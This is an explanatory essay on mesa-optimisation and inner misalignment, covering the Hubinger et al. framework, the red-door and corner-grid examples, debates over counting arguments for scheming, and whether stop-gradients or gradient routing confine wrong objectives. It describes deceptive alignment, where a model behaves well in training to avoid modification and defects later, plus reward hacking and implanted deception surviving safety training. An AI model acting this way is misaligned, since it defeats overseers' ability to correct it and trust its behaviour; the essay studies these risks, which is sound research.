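# Mesa-optimisation, and whether training a model in separate parts reduces inner misalignment

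## What a mesa-optimiser is, and what it means to train a model in parts

Mesa-optimisation occurs when a training process, which is itself a search for good models, produces a model that runs its own search. The two searches can have different objectives, in which case a capable system may work towards something its programmers never asked for. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term and most of the subject's vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They took "mesa" from Greek as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimiser is one level above an optimiser and tunes it, while a mesa-optimiser is one level below and is produced by it.

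Training in parts refers to methods that keep tasks, objectives or learning signals separate while a model learns. Engineers routinely use these methods, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. Some safety researchers hope the same methods could prevent a wrong objective from forming, or confine it to a removable part of the model.

### Optimising and being optimised

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a set of options, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A car's navigation system is an optimiser because it compares routes and keeps the one with the shortest travel time. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does not search for ways of doing so. A person did the searching earlier, by going through possible designs and choosing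 one that worked.

Most image classifiers resemble the cap. Training tunes a classifier to make few errors, but the finished network only turns pixels into a label. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a popular retelling of the paper, gives the example of a program that sorts cats from dogs by carrying out learned responses, without planning.

A neural network can contain a search. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning system (one that learns from rewards for its actions) that estimates the value of an action by running a tree search over possible futures in its own internal representation of the environment. TreeQN's designers built in this search deliberately. The concern about mesa-optimisers is that training could produce a similar search that nobody designed, because searching raised the score.

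The definition is based on a system's internal structure rather than its behaviour. Hubinger explained in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that a model that searches by an objective and one that runs on a bundle of heuristics may act identically throughout training but very differently on something new. A definition based on behaviour could not distinguish them beforehand. Applying the structural definition requires looking inside the network, and even that can mislead. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, gave the example of a toy program that finds the shortest path through a maze. It has a variable called "my_utility", set to the length of the path, and a function called "my_maximizer" that in fact minimises. Hubinger answered that the program's objective is the short path, whatever the labels suggest, because that is what the search selects for.

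"Risks from Learned Optimization", which introduced the definition, assumes that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but acknowledges that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

### Two optimisers and their objectives

When training produces a network that itself performs search, there are two optimisers. The base optimiser is the training process, usually gradient descent, which selects a model according to the base objective, a loss to keep low or a reward to keep high. The mesa-optimiser is the trained model, whose own search selects actions or plans according to the mesa-objective. Programmers write only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective the base optimiser found that led to good scores in training.

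Hubinger and colleagues express the relation in two equations, on the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimiser always finds the best policy by its mesa-objective:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, and π is a policy, the rule that turns situations into actions. In the first equation, training picks the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. The mesa-objective appears only in the second equation, so training never scores it directly, and two models with different mesa-objectives get the same score if their policies match on the training data.

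An observer can also ascribe a behavioural objective to a system, based on how it behaves. Formally, this is the objective that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the behaviour that seems to pursue it. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, though the objective is just to behave as that bottle cap behaves, which is useless. On AXRP, Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. The agents clearly behaved as if they were trying to win, but he guessed that internally they were mostly a collection of heuristics that training had selected for winning, with no very coherent mesa-objective.

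These terms split the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment is agreement between the programmers' intended goal and the base objective, and inner alignment is agreement between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between these last two objectives. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the phrase is sometimes used more loosely for any difference between the ideal solution to a training problem and the solution that training produces, which would include an ordinary error such as misclassifying a photograph. The narrower sense is the one that matters for mesa-optimisers.

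The standard example is biological evolution, which, to a first approximation, selects organisms for how well they pass on their genes. Plants respond to their surroundings with heuristics that evolution has already tuned. Human brains also plan, but for things such as food and company, with little regard for spreading genes. In the environment of early humans, pursuing those aims went together with reproduction, but the two can diverge, as when people decide not to have children. In this example, evolution is the base optimiser and the brain is a mesa-optimiser with its own mesa-objective.

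Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny, and they offer it as an evocative comparison and "to some extent, an existence proof". Hubinger later called humans a relatively non-central example and warned that people go astray by thinking too much about them. The analogy helps keep the terms straight, but it is weak evidence about what gradient descent will produce in a neural network.

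### Red doors

The case that Hubinger and colleagues worry about most is a mesa-optimiser that looks fine until its surroundings change. Their toy example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective pays 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A different objective, 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise, gives exactly the same scores in every training maze. Now someone puts the agent in a maze with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors. It may go to the blue door, and then its alignment was robust. It may go, just as skilfully, to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment: the two objectives agree on the training data and part company elsewhere. (The agent may also blunder about and reach neither, which is a plain failure of skill.)

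In a variant that Hubinger often gives, the training mazes are small and have a green arrow at the exit, while the test mazes are larger and have the arrow somewhere in the middle. An agent that goes to the arrow and stops there can still navigate mazes, but it is no longer pursuing the intended goal of reaching the exit.

Researchers call that outcome goal misgeneralisation, meaning the competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations. The term doesn't imply that the agent performs a search internally. Both this term and "mesa-optimisation" are still in use. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) treats goal misgeneralisation as how the inner alignment problem shows itself, and still explains mesa-optimisation using the 2019 wording. The distinction matters when judging evidence, because an agent's walking to the arrow shows goal misgeneralisation but doesn't by itself show that the agent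 is a mesa-optimiser.

Deceptive alignment is an especially awkward form of pseudo-alignment because good behaviour in training would not be evidence of a good mesa-objective. Suppose a model's mesa-objective is to reach the arrow, but the model also represents that training rewards reaching the exit and will alter models that do otherwise. Its search may then favour going to the exit during training so that it can reach arrows afterwards.

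### No agent inside the network

A mesa-optimiser is a neural network that implements a search, which is one of many types of algorithm that training might find. Hubinger and colleagues explicitly warn that the term does not mean a subsystem or subagent within the network, though talk of a model with its own objective can suggest one. Astral Codex Ten writes that evolution "created a second optimizer", meaning the brain. That description is reasonable for evolution, but applying it to machine learning may lead a reader to look for a second optimiser inside the model.

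Training a model in separate parts may not confine a mesa-optimiser to one of them. A search needs options to compare, predictions of what each would lead to, and a way to score them, but the definition of a mesa-optimiser doesn't require one region of the network to supply all three. Anyone who claims that a training method keeps the search, or its objective, inside one part therefore has to show that it does.

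### Passing a value forward and blocking the lesson

The mechanics of training show what such methods can block. A loss is a number that measures how far a network's outputs are from the right answers. In the forward pass, the network computes its output from the input, layer by layer. In the backward pass, the training software works back from the loss through the same layers and computes each parameter's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves each parameter a small step against its gradient, and the cycle repeats.

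The backward pass uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate an early parameter's effect on the loss by multiplying the effects along the path between them. In the university lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) estimates that testing each parameter in turn would take about a million forward passes for a network with a million parameters, while this method takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

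A model with two weights is enough to show this. The first weight, w1 = 2, multiplies an input of 1 to give 2, and the second, w2 = 3, multiplies that to give an output of 6. The target is 10, so the error (output minus target) is −4, and the loss, defined as half the squared error, is 8. The gradient for w2 is the error times the input to w2, or −4 × 2 = −8. Since w1 affects the loss through w2, its gradient is the error times w2 times the original input, or −4 × 3 × 1 = −12. Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight slightly would lower the loss.

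A stop-gradient is an operation that an engineer can place between the two. The documentation of JAX, a software library for machine learning, defines it as returning its input unchanged while differentiation treats that input as a constant. In the library's own example, the square of 3 is 9 with or without the operation, and the gradient drops from 6 to 0. Placed between w1 and w2, with a learning rate (the size of the step) of 0.1, it has this effect:

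| | Ordinary training | Stop-gradient between w1 and w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output before the step | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient for w1 | −12 | 0 |
| Gradient for w2 | −8 | −8 |
| w1 after the step | 3.2 | 2 |
| w2 after the step | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Output after the step | 12.16 | 7.6 |

The loss no longer changes w1. It still changes w2 by the same amount as before, and that amount depends on the 2 that arrives from w1. If training continues, w2 settles at 5, because 5 times 2 is 10. That value is right only while w1 stays at 2. If another loss later moved w1 to 1, the output would fall to 5. The stop-gradient therefore prevents this loss from shaping the first part, while the second part keeps adapting to whatever the first part sends. The first part also keeps sending its number to the second when the system is in use after training. Any information that one part passes to another at that stage is a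 run-time link, and a stop-gradient leaves all such links open.

### Three things to keep apart

"Training in parts" covers separations of three sorts, and a system can have one without the others.

The parts can be trained on separate tasks or separate data. Hanada's lecture notes describe the ensemble, a common remedy for models that learn accidents of their training set. If a collection of pet photographs has a few white dogs and no white cats, a model may learn that white means dog. An engineer who trains several models on different collections and averages their answers can expect the other models to outweigh that mistake. The models exchange nothing, in training or in use, until their answers are averaged. The remedy depends on the collections differing in the right respect. If every door in ten sets of mazes were red, ten agents trained on one set each could all learn "go to red".

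The parts of a model can have separate objectives. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces fake images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Each has its own loss, and lowering one tends to raise the other. Their training is still connected, because the generator learns from gradients that pass back through the discriminator.

An engineer can also cut a gradient pathway while leaving the task and the objective whole. JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* guide illustrates this with temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate how much reward an agent can expect from a given state. The method compares the estimate for the state the agent has just left with a target, which is the reward it received plus the estimate for the state it has reached. The same weights produce both estimates. In the guide's example, the old estimate is −0.1 and the target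 is 1.1. Ordinary differentiation changes the three weights in proportion to −1.2, 1.2 and −1.2. This raises the old estimate but also lowers the new one, so the gap closes partly because the target falls. With a stop-gradient around the target, the changes become 1.2, 2.4 and −1.2, which is the update the method requires. The guide also mentions using stop-gradients to separate objectives, so that one loss changes only some of a network's parameters while a different loss trains the rest.

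Safety proposals build on the same separations. Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting tasks by building many narrow AI services instead of one general system. They also suggest training a model only to predict the base objective and attaching it to a hand-written search. In gradient routing, a more recent technique, the data determine which pathways gradients can flow through.

None of these methods came with a guarantee about mesa-objectives. The everyday examples provide little evidence either way, because an averaged set of pet classifiers has no mesa-objective. The question is whether separating tasks, objectives or gradient pathways during training makes a wrong mesa-objective less likely to form, or easier to remove once formed, in a system whose parts still exchange information when it runs.

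## Why learned optimisers with goals of their own are expected, and why some doubt it

Whether training in parts could prevent a wrong mesa-objective depends on why one would form. Hubinger and colleagues argue that, on some tasks, gradient descent gets a better score from a model that searches than from one that only stores responses, and that nothing in training ensures that the search uses the objective the programmers wrote. The argument is theoretical, and they call the work speculative. In 2019 they expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those that existed. It was also hard to check whether a given network was an optimiser, because the term had no precise general definition. Other researchers have since disputed both parts of the argument.

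### Tuning in advance or searching at run time

A few simple rules give perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so a network that learns the game only has to store them, but no one can list a good reply to every chess position. The strongest chess programs of the time combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search that looks ahead through possible moves. Hubinger and colleagues think that if a network without a built-in search could be trained to play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn a similar search.

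"Risks from Learned Optimization" compares the two approaches by measuring optimisation power in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. The paper hypothesises that reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits, which can come from either optimiser. The base optimiser contributes bits during training by tuning the model's responses. A mesa-optimiser contributes them at run time by comparing actions for the current situation. Tuned responses have to work in every situation the model will meet, while a search only has to find a good action for the current one.

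A toy model makes the trade-off exact. Suppose an environment consists of N tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training applies P bits in total. Building a search that contributes x bits at run time uses up f(x) of them, and the remaining P − f(x) go into tuning. Tuning has to cover all N tasks, so each task gets (P − f(x))/N bits from it. Each task also gets the full x bits from the search, because the search runs afresh every time. If training finds the best division, the amount of search is

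$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \quad \text{subject to} \quad P - f(x) \ge 0$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N. One more bit of search adds one bit to every task and takes f′(x) bits of training. Using those training bits for tuning instead would add only f′(x)/N bits to each task. More search is therefore worth building until the next bit of it takes N bits of training, so the best amount of search increases with the number of tasks.

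Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. For illustration, let f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. The best amount of search is then N/2 bits, up to a maximum of 100 bits, which uses the whole budget.

| Number of tasks, N | Bits per task with tuning alone | Best amount of search, x | Bits per task from tuning alongside it | Total bits per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 |
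| 100 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With ten tasks, search improves the total by 0.25 per cent. With 200, it doubles the total, and the best model only searches. These figures depend entirely on the choice of f, but any f that gets steadily steeper gives the same trend.

The model's assumptions matter more than its arithmetic. Real tasks overlap, and a response tuned for one often helps with another, so the effective N is smaller than a count of situations would suggest. That count also depends on how finely one divides the environment. The model assumes that the effort needed to build a search algorithm does not depend on N, because such an algorithm looks much the same whatever the task. Hubinger and colleagues admit that this is only roughly true. The model still supports the qualitative claim that varied tasks favour search, which is why they suggest using narrow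 tasks to prevent learned optimisers from arising.

### Short programs, partial programs and memory

Like variety, a preference for simplicity could favour search. Training tends to favour models that are simple to describe, and a search can be a short description of a complicated policy. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system that must output a path through one long, intricate maze. A program that lists every turn is long, while a general path-finding algorithm is fairly short. Training with a strong enough preference for short programs might therefore produce an algorithm that solves any maze, even if the training data contained only one. Search loses this advantage when the data has no structure to exploit, as with a classifier for random noise, which can only memorise.

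A preference for speed has the opposite effect. Searching takes time, so a penalty on run time favours heuristics worked out during training. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimiser.

Even when a search would get the best score, gradient descent might not find it. It moves in small steps, and roughly speaking each step has to improve the score, so it can build a search only if the unfinished versions already help, and half a planner may be no use. The toy formula has no term for this, but one is easy to add. Suppose training must use a fixed 1,600 bits before a search contributes anything, so that f(x) = 1,600 + x². Search is then worth including only when there are more than 80 tasks. The best model has no search at 79 tasks and just over 40 bits of it at 81, so on these assumptions a small increase in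 variety could turn a model with no search into one with substantial search.

The network's design also affects how likely a mesa-optimiser is to emerge. A lookup table that learns each answer separately can never be one, but a large, flexible network can represent many algorithms that are. Memory makes one more likely because a network that can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to compute. Hubinger and colleagues had in mind recurrent networks, which pass information from one time step to the next. A language model that writes out its working and reads it back gains some of the same advantage.

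They also note that humans often act as optimisers, so a model that predicts human behaviour may need machinery for reasoning about optimisation, which it could then use to choose its own outputs. This could happen even when the task does not mention people, as long as people produced the training data.

Large language models meet several of these conditions. They are big and learn from extremely varied material, most of it written by people. That makes search more plausible in them than in a classifier of pet photographs, but it doesn't show that gradient descent has produced an optimiser.

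### Why the learned objective can be the wrong one

Training scores only a mesa-optimiser's policy, so if two mesa-objectives produce the same actions on all the training data, the score does not push gradient descent towards one over the other.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a lamp. During training, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The base objective rewards lamplight. An agent that maximises lamplight and one that maximises button presses will both press the button as often as they can. The reward arrives with the light and not with the press, so the training environment contains the information needed to tell these objectives apart. But a process that selects on outputs can't use it when the outputs are the same.

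They call this problem unidentifiability. Each objective that fits the training data but differs elsewhere is another way to be pseudo-aligned, so they conclude that most mesa-optimisers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned. This is an early version of what researchers now call a counting argument, which infers that training is likely to find an objective of a certain kind because there are many objectives of that kind. Much of the later criticism concerns that inference.

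Their other reasons don't depend on a count. One is that a proxy saves computation. If humans cared directly about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Evolution instead made children dislike pain, so they don't have to work this out. In the same way, a base optimiser can build useful proxies into the mesa-objective, leaving more run-time computation for planning. The proxy only has to correlate with the base objective reliably enough in training.

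This complicates the case for penalising slow computation. The penalty makes a search less likely to form, but if one forms anyway, the penalty favours using a proxy that is quick to compute over modelling the full base objective.

The order in which a network learns things may also favour proxies. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter to improve the score given the current state of all the others, so a new component develops only once the components it depends on are useful. To pursue a proxy, a model needs to predict how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the base objective through that proxy, it must also model how the proxy affects the base objective, which brings no benefit until it can predict its effect on the proxy. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect that a mesa-optimiser might first become good at pursuing proxies and only later, if at all, come to pursue the base objective.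 They call this argument informal, and it assumes that the model's computation divides neatly into such components.

Engineers could try to remove wrong objectives by adding training situations in which those objectives give bad results. In a maze with blue doors, for example, an agent that goes to red things would do badly. But there may be many objectives to rule out. Hubinger and colleagues suppose that gradient descent reaches objectives with shorter descriptions more easily, so any wrong objective with a shorter description than the intended one could be a problem. About a million strings are shorter than 20 bits, and about a billion are shorter than 30. These counts are upper limits, because most of the strings would not describe a sensible objective and one blue door rules out many objectives at once. They still suggest that the problem gets much harder as the intended objective becomes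 more complicated.

### Four cleaning robots

Hubinger and colleagues classify pseudo-alignment by why the two objectives agree in training. In proxy alignment, the mesa-objective correlates with the base objective on the training data. For example, a cleaning robot's mesa-objective might be the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Sweeping cleans the floor, so the robot scores well. If it can later scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will, so that it can sweep again.

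The causal connection can also run the other way. A robot's mesa-objective might be to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to do this is to clean the floor, but in a house with potted plants it may be to vacuum up the soil. A clean floor is a means to this robot's objective, whereas for the previous robot it was a side effect. More generally, some third thing raises both the base objective and the mesa-objective in training, and the two can stop agreeing wherever it no longer does so.

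In approximate alignment, the mesa-objective differs slightly from the base objective because the network can't represent the base objective exactly. Hubinger and colleagues give no robot example for this case, but one would be a robot whose internal measure of cleanliness ignores dust below a certain size. A bigger network could reduce the error, but it would also have more capacity to learn a search algorithm.

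In suboptimality alignment, a model behaves well only because of a mistake. For example, a robot might have the mesa-objective of minimising the total amount of stuff in existence, and a model of the world that wrongly treats the dirt it cleans up as destroyed. The robot will clean until its model of the world improves, then look for other ways to reduce the amount of stuff. A developer who made the robot more capable after testing it would therefore remove the mistake that made it useful.

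### Deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment is a form of proxy alignment in which the model behaves well during training as a means to another goal. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a robot moves on a grid for five episodes, and training can modify it after each of the first two. The base objective is to reach corner A, and the mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, training leaves its objective unchanged and it can go to B in the remaining three. A search that accounts for all five episodes will select the second plan.

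The example assumes that the robot's internal model already contains these rules. In general, Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment. First, the mesa-objective must concern what happens after training has changed the parameters, since otherwise the mesa-optimiser gains nothing by waiting. Second, the mesa-optimiser must represent that training is selecting it by a particular base objective, and have some idea of what that objective is. Third, it must expect the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something it does.

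"Risks from Learned Optimization" treats whether the conditions for deceptive alignment are possible separately from whether they are likely. It is unclear what would give a model an objective that extends across parameter updates, unless the task itself required planning over that span. Looking for chances to defect also takes computation that could have gone into the task, which counts against deception when computation time is limited. But a deceptive model scores well, so the base objective puts little further pressure on its mesa-objective to change. The theory explains how a wrong objective could persist through training once present, but not how often one would arise.

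### Does a model learn to want its reward?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks much of this discussion starts from a mistaken picture of what reward does. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza would be a reward optimiser if it preferred getting the reward without the pizza to eating the pizza without the reward. Turner argues that we should not expect capable agents to become reward optimisers merely because we train them with reward.

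The mechanics of training explain why. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement-learning algorithms, an agent in situation s takes an action a and receives a reward R. The software then changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where α is the learning rate and the last term is the direction that makes the action more probable in that situation. A positive reward makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did, and a larger reward makes the change bigger. R is only a multiplier. Nothing in the formula puts a representation of the reward into the network, or makes the network's computations aim at it. If an agent eats pizza and gets a reward, the update strengthens whatever led it to the pizza. If it has never tampered with the machine that issues the reward, no update has strengthened a tendency to tamper.

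Turner's argument challenges the 2019 paper less than it may seem to. Hubinger and colleagues also hold that the mesa-objective need not match the base objective, and the agent that goes to red doors is not a reward optimiser either. Turner argues against the assumption that a capable agent will pursue reward by default. The argument also means that the existence of a mesa-objective has to be established, since an update that strengthens tendencies could leave an agent with many of them and no single objective.

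The main published reply is that Turner's argument applies to only some algorithms. In September 2023 Turner added a note that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO, which adjust the policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment. The pseudonymous writer gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. One can naturally say that a system optimises for predicted reward if it is designed to predict the reward of each plan and carry out the best one, as AlphaZero-style game players are. Some critics also point to language models that obtain a high score without doing the task they were given. These cases show that training can strengthen such behaviour, but isolated cheating doesn't establish the reliable preference for reward over the task that Turner's definition requires.

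*When is reward ever the optimization target* takes up this disagreement and rightly asks for proofs, or failing that experiments, that show which algorithms produce reward optimisers. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because "the target of reinforcement learning" can mean what the training algorithm selects for or what the trained policy pursues. Turner's claim is about what the policy pursues. His point about the mechanics of training holds for policies trained by policy gradients. It means we shouldn't presume that these policies pursue reward, but they still could. An agent that represents its reward and plans to get it would also receive high rewards, and the same update would strengthen the computations behind that planning.

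### Must the loss describe what people want?

Turner's other criticism is that dividing the problem into inner and outer alignment makes it harder than it needs to be. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary of the essay (2023) describes the strategy he criticises. Developers first capture what they want very closely in a loss function, then train a model on that loss, and finally get the model to care only about optimising it. Turner argues that each step involves a serious and unnecessary difficulty, or an unnecessary assumption.

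He calls the first step robust grading. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he argues that writing an objective which stays safe when a very capable agent optimises it directly may be harder than the whole alignment problem. He also considers such an objective unnecessary, because loss functions are tools that "chisel circuits" into a network and don't have to describe the goal. For example, developers might penalise a cleaning robot whenever it breaks a vase. The penalty is a very incomplete description of good cleaning, and a robot that cared about nothing else might lock the vases away and never clean. But the penalty could still give the robot a general tendency to move carefully, which is why the developers used it.

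Hubinger and colleagues had already partly conceded this point in their 2019 paper. They wrote that if developers could keep a system from becoming an optimiser, it might be safe to train it on an objective that doesn't perfectly match their intentions, because the system might not push that objective to extremes. They disagree with Turner most about models that search using an explicit objective. Such a model will look for whatever scores highest, and a loss function that merely encouraged useful tendencies gives little assurance about what that will be. Turner's view is strongest for models whose behaviour comes from many learned tendencies with no overall search. Whether the inner/outer division is useful therefore depends partly on what is inside trained networks, which neither essay could determine by argument.

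His criticism does expose an ambiguity in the goal of inner alignment. Agreement with the base objective is desirable only if that objective is good. If the reward signal has a loophole, a model that pursues the signal exactly is inner-aligned and will use the loophole.

### The counting argument and its parody

The most direct criticism of the case for expecting wrong objectives targets the inference that misaligned goals are likely because there are many of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of this inference. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then a draw from the space will probably be an X. Here the Xs are misaligned goals and the Ys are acceptable ones.

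In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute a counting argument about scheming, which is close to deceptive alignment. A schemer behaves well in training in order to pursue other ends later. Their main source is Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*. According to the argument there, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, while a schemer can have almost any goal, since almost any goal gives it a reason to do well in training. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

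They answer with a parody that has the same structure but is about overfitting, which is when a network fits its training data but fails on new data. A network that generalises has to give particular answers on new data, whereas one that overfits can give any answers. More possible networks therefore overfit than generalise, so training should produce one that overfits. It usually doesn't, so they conclude that this form of argument is flawed.

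An experiment with addition shows how poorly counting functions predicts what a network will learn. There are 100 million pairs of numbers below 10,000, and 19,999 possible sums. One network was trained on 992 of these problems. The number of functions that answer all 992 correctly, and give any answers to the remaining pairs, has more than 430 million digits. The share of those functions that get even half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. A function drawn uniformly at random from them would almost certainly show no grasp of addition beyond the 992 problems, but the trained network did generalise.

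Networks can represent the bad functions, and bad solutions are plentiful, but gradient descent avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded failure on held-out data. This produced networks with nearly perfect training accuracy that did no better than chance on new examples. Many of these were close, in their parameters, to the good networks that ordinary training finds. In one case ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on the test data, while nearby networks that fitted the training data equally well scored below 53 per cent.

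Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when nothing is known to favour any of them. The result depends on how one lists the outcomes. Listing a die's six faces gives each a probability of one in six, but listing every orientation it could have in the air, and treating those as equally likely, would predict that a die at rest balances on a corner much of the time. They think treating all goals as equally likely is no better justified, and they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

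The parody succeeds against a uniform count of functions, but it is less clear that it carries over to goals. Most functions that overfit are complicated, so a preference for simple functions would be enough to exclude them. But "go to the red thing" is about as simple as "go to the door", and an agent that learned it would do well on any new maze with red doors. A trained model can generalise extremely well in the ordinary sense and still have learned the wrong one of two simple rules that both fit the training data.

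### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied that the parody counts functions when it should count the programs, or the settings of a network, that implement them. Suppose a memory has 100 bits. If a simple rule takes up 20 bits, the other 80 can hold anything, so 2⁸⁰ settings of the memory implement the rule. If a table of memorised answers takes up 60 bits, only 2⁴⁰ settings contain it, even if the remaining 40 bits can encode arbitrary behaviour on new data. The simple rule therefore has about a trillion times as many settings. This kind of count predicts that networks generalise, so their generalisation is not evidence against it.

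As one commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay observed, the reply saves the counting argument by making it an argument about simplicity. A shorter specification leaves more bits free, so counting is equivalent to measuring length. The question is then whether a schemer's goal or an acceptable one is simpler. A schemer could have a very simple goal, but it also needs the machinery to work out which behaviour training rewards and when to defect. Belrose and Pope expect neural networks to be biased against scheming. They argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. They also deny that we can learn much about gradient descent from arguments about the shortest program.

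Hubinger agreed that the right thing to count would be actual network parameters, but said nobody understands them well enough to do so. He thought his group's experiments were better evidence. Researchers deliberately trained deceptive behaviour into language models, and safety training then failed to remove it from the larger ones. Critics replied, fairly, that this shows how well an implanted behaviour can persist, not that training would produce it unprompted.

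Carlsmith's reply was more modest. His case had never depended on treating every possible outcome as equally likely, and Belrose and Pope acknowledge that he prefers what he calls the hazy counting argument. The argument is that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a specific reason to rule it out. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate on Saturday, in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian. Someone who knows nothing of Bob's tastes should take seriously the possibility that he ate at a Chinese restaurant. Learning that Bob played golf last week, even though the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, shows that he has preferences but not that he dislikes Chinese food.

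Gradient descent avoids overfitting, so it must be strongly biased towards some functions over others, and the question is whether that bias also excludes schemers. Carlsmith says that evidence on this would quickly outweigh any counting argument, and that he would welcome it. He also points out that some arguments for scheming do more than restate the counting argument, though they too rely partly on the wide variety of goals that could lead to scheming. In one, a model learns a proxy goal early in training, before it has any representation of the training process, and starts to protect that goal once it has one. The parody also doesn't affect the arguments that proxies save computation and that a network learns to pursue them first, since neither depends on counting.

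After these exchanges, none of the participants defends a uniform count over functions, and none has measured which goals gradient descent tends to produce. The dispute was still going in May 2026, when *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* appeared. The strict counting argument gives little reason to expect a wrong mesa-objective, but the 0.1 per cent figure goes well beyond what the parody can support. That figure rests on claims about gradient descent's tendencies that Belrose and Pope sketched and promised to develop.

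### Goals as descriptions of behaviour

Belrose and Pope also question whether an inner objective would matter if a model had one. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system searches over options using an explicit objective, but its choices depend as much on what the language model tends to propose as on the classifier. As the number of candidates grows, they expect the system to find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect it to find plans to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

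They use the term goal realism for the view that a system's goals explain its behaviour. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns many tendencies that different contexts activate, and that a goal is a compact description of the result. Carlsmith objects that explicit goals seem to explain some human behaviour, as when a person buys a ticket to New York because they plan to go there. If an AI system made and followed plans in the same way, it would be hard to dismiss its goal as a mere description.

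The hospital example is more useful for showing the limits of the term "mesa-objective" than for reassurance. An observer who found an objective inside a network could not predict its behaviour from that alone, because the behaviour also depends on which options reach the search. But a hospital that cleans forever and never operates is still a serious failure, and it can happen without anyone scheming.

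### What the doubts mean for training in parts

If the doubters are right, there may be few inner searches for training in parts to prevent, but the method would still matter. On Turner's account, each update strengthens some of the computations that produced the output, and the loss helps determine which. A stop-gradient or a gradient mask also helps determine this, because it limits which parameters an update can reach. Developers could use it to keep a tendency learned from one kind of data from spreading through the whole network, or to put the tendency where they can remove it. Neither use requires the tendency to be an objective or the network to search.

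The change of view alters what would count as success. Someone worried about mesa-optimisers wants to know whether a search has formed and what it selects for, while someone who thinks in terms of tendencies wants to know which ones training has strengthened and how the system behaves when several are active at once in an unfamiliar situation. On either view, training a model in parts does not automatically protect against inner misalignment. If one part of a network learns only from mazes with red doors, a tendency to approach red things will still score perfectly there, and a mask that confines the update to that part will not correct it.

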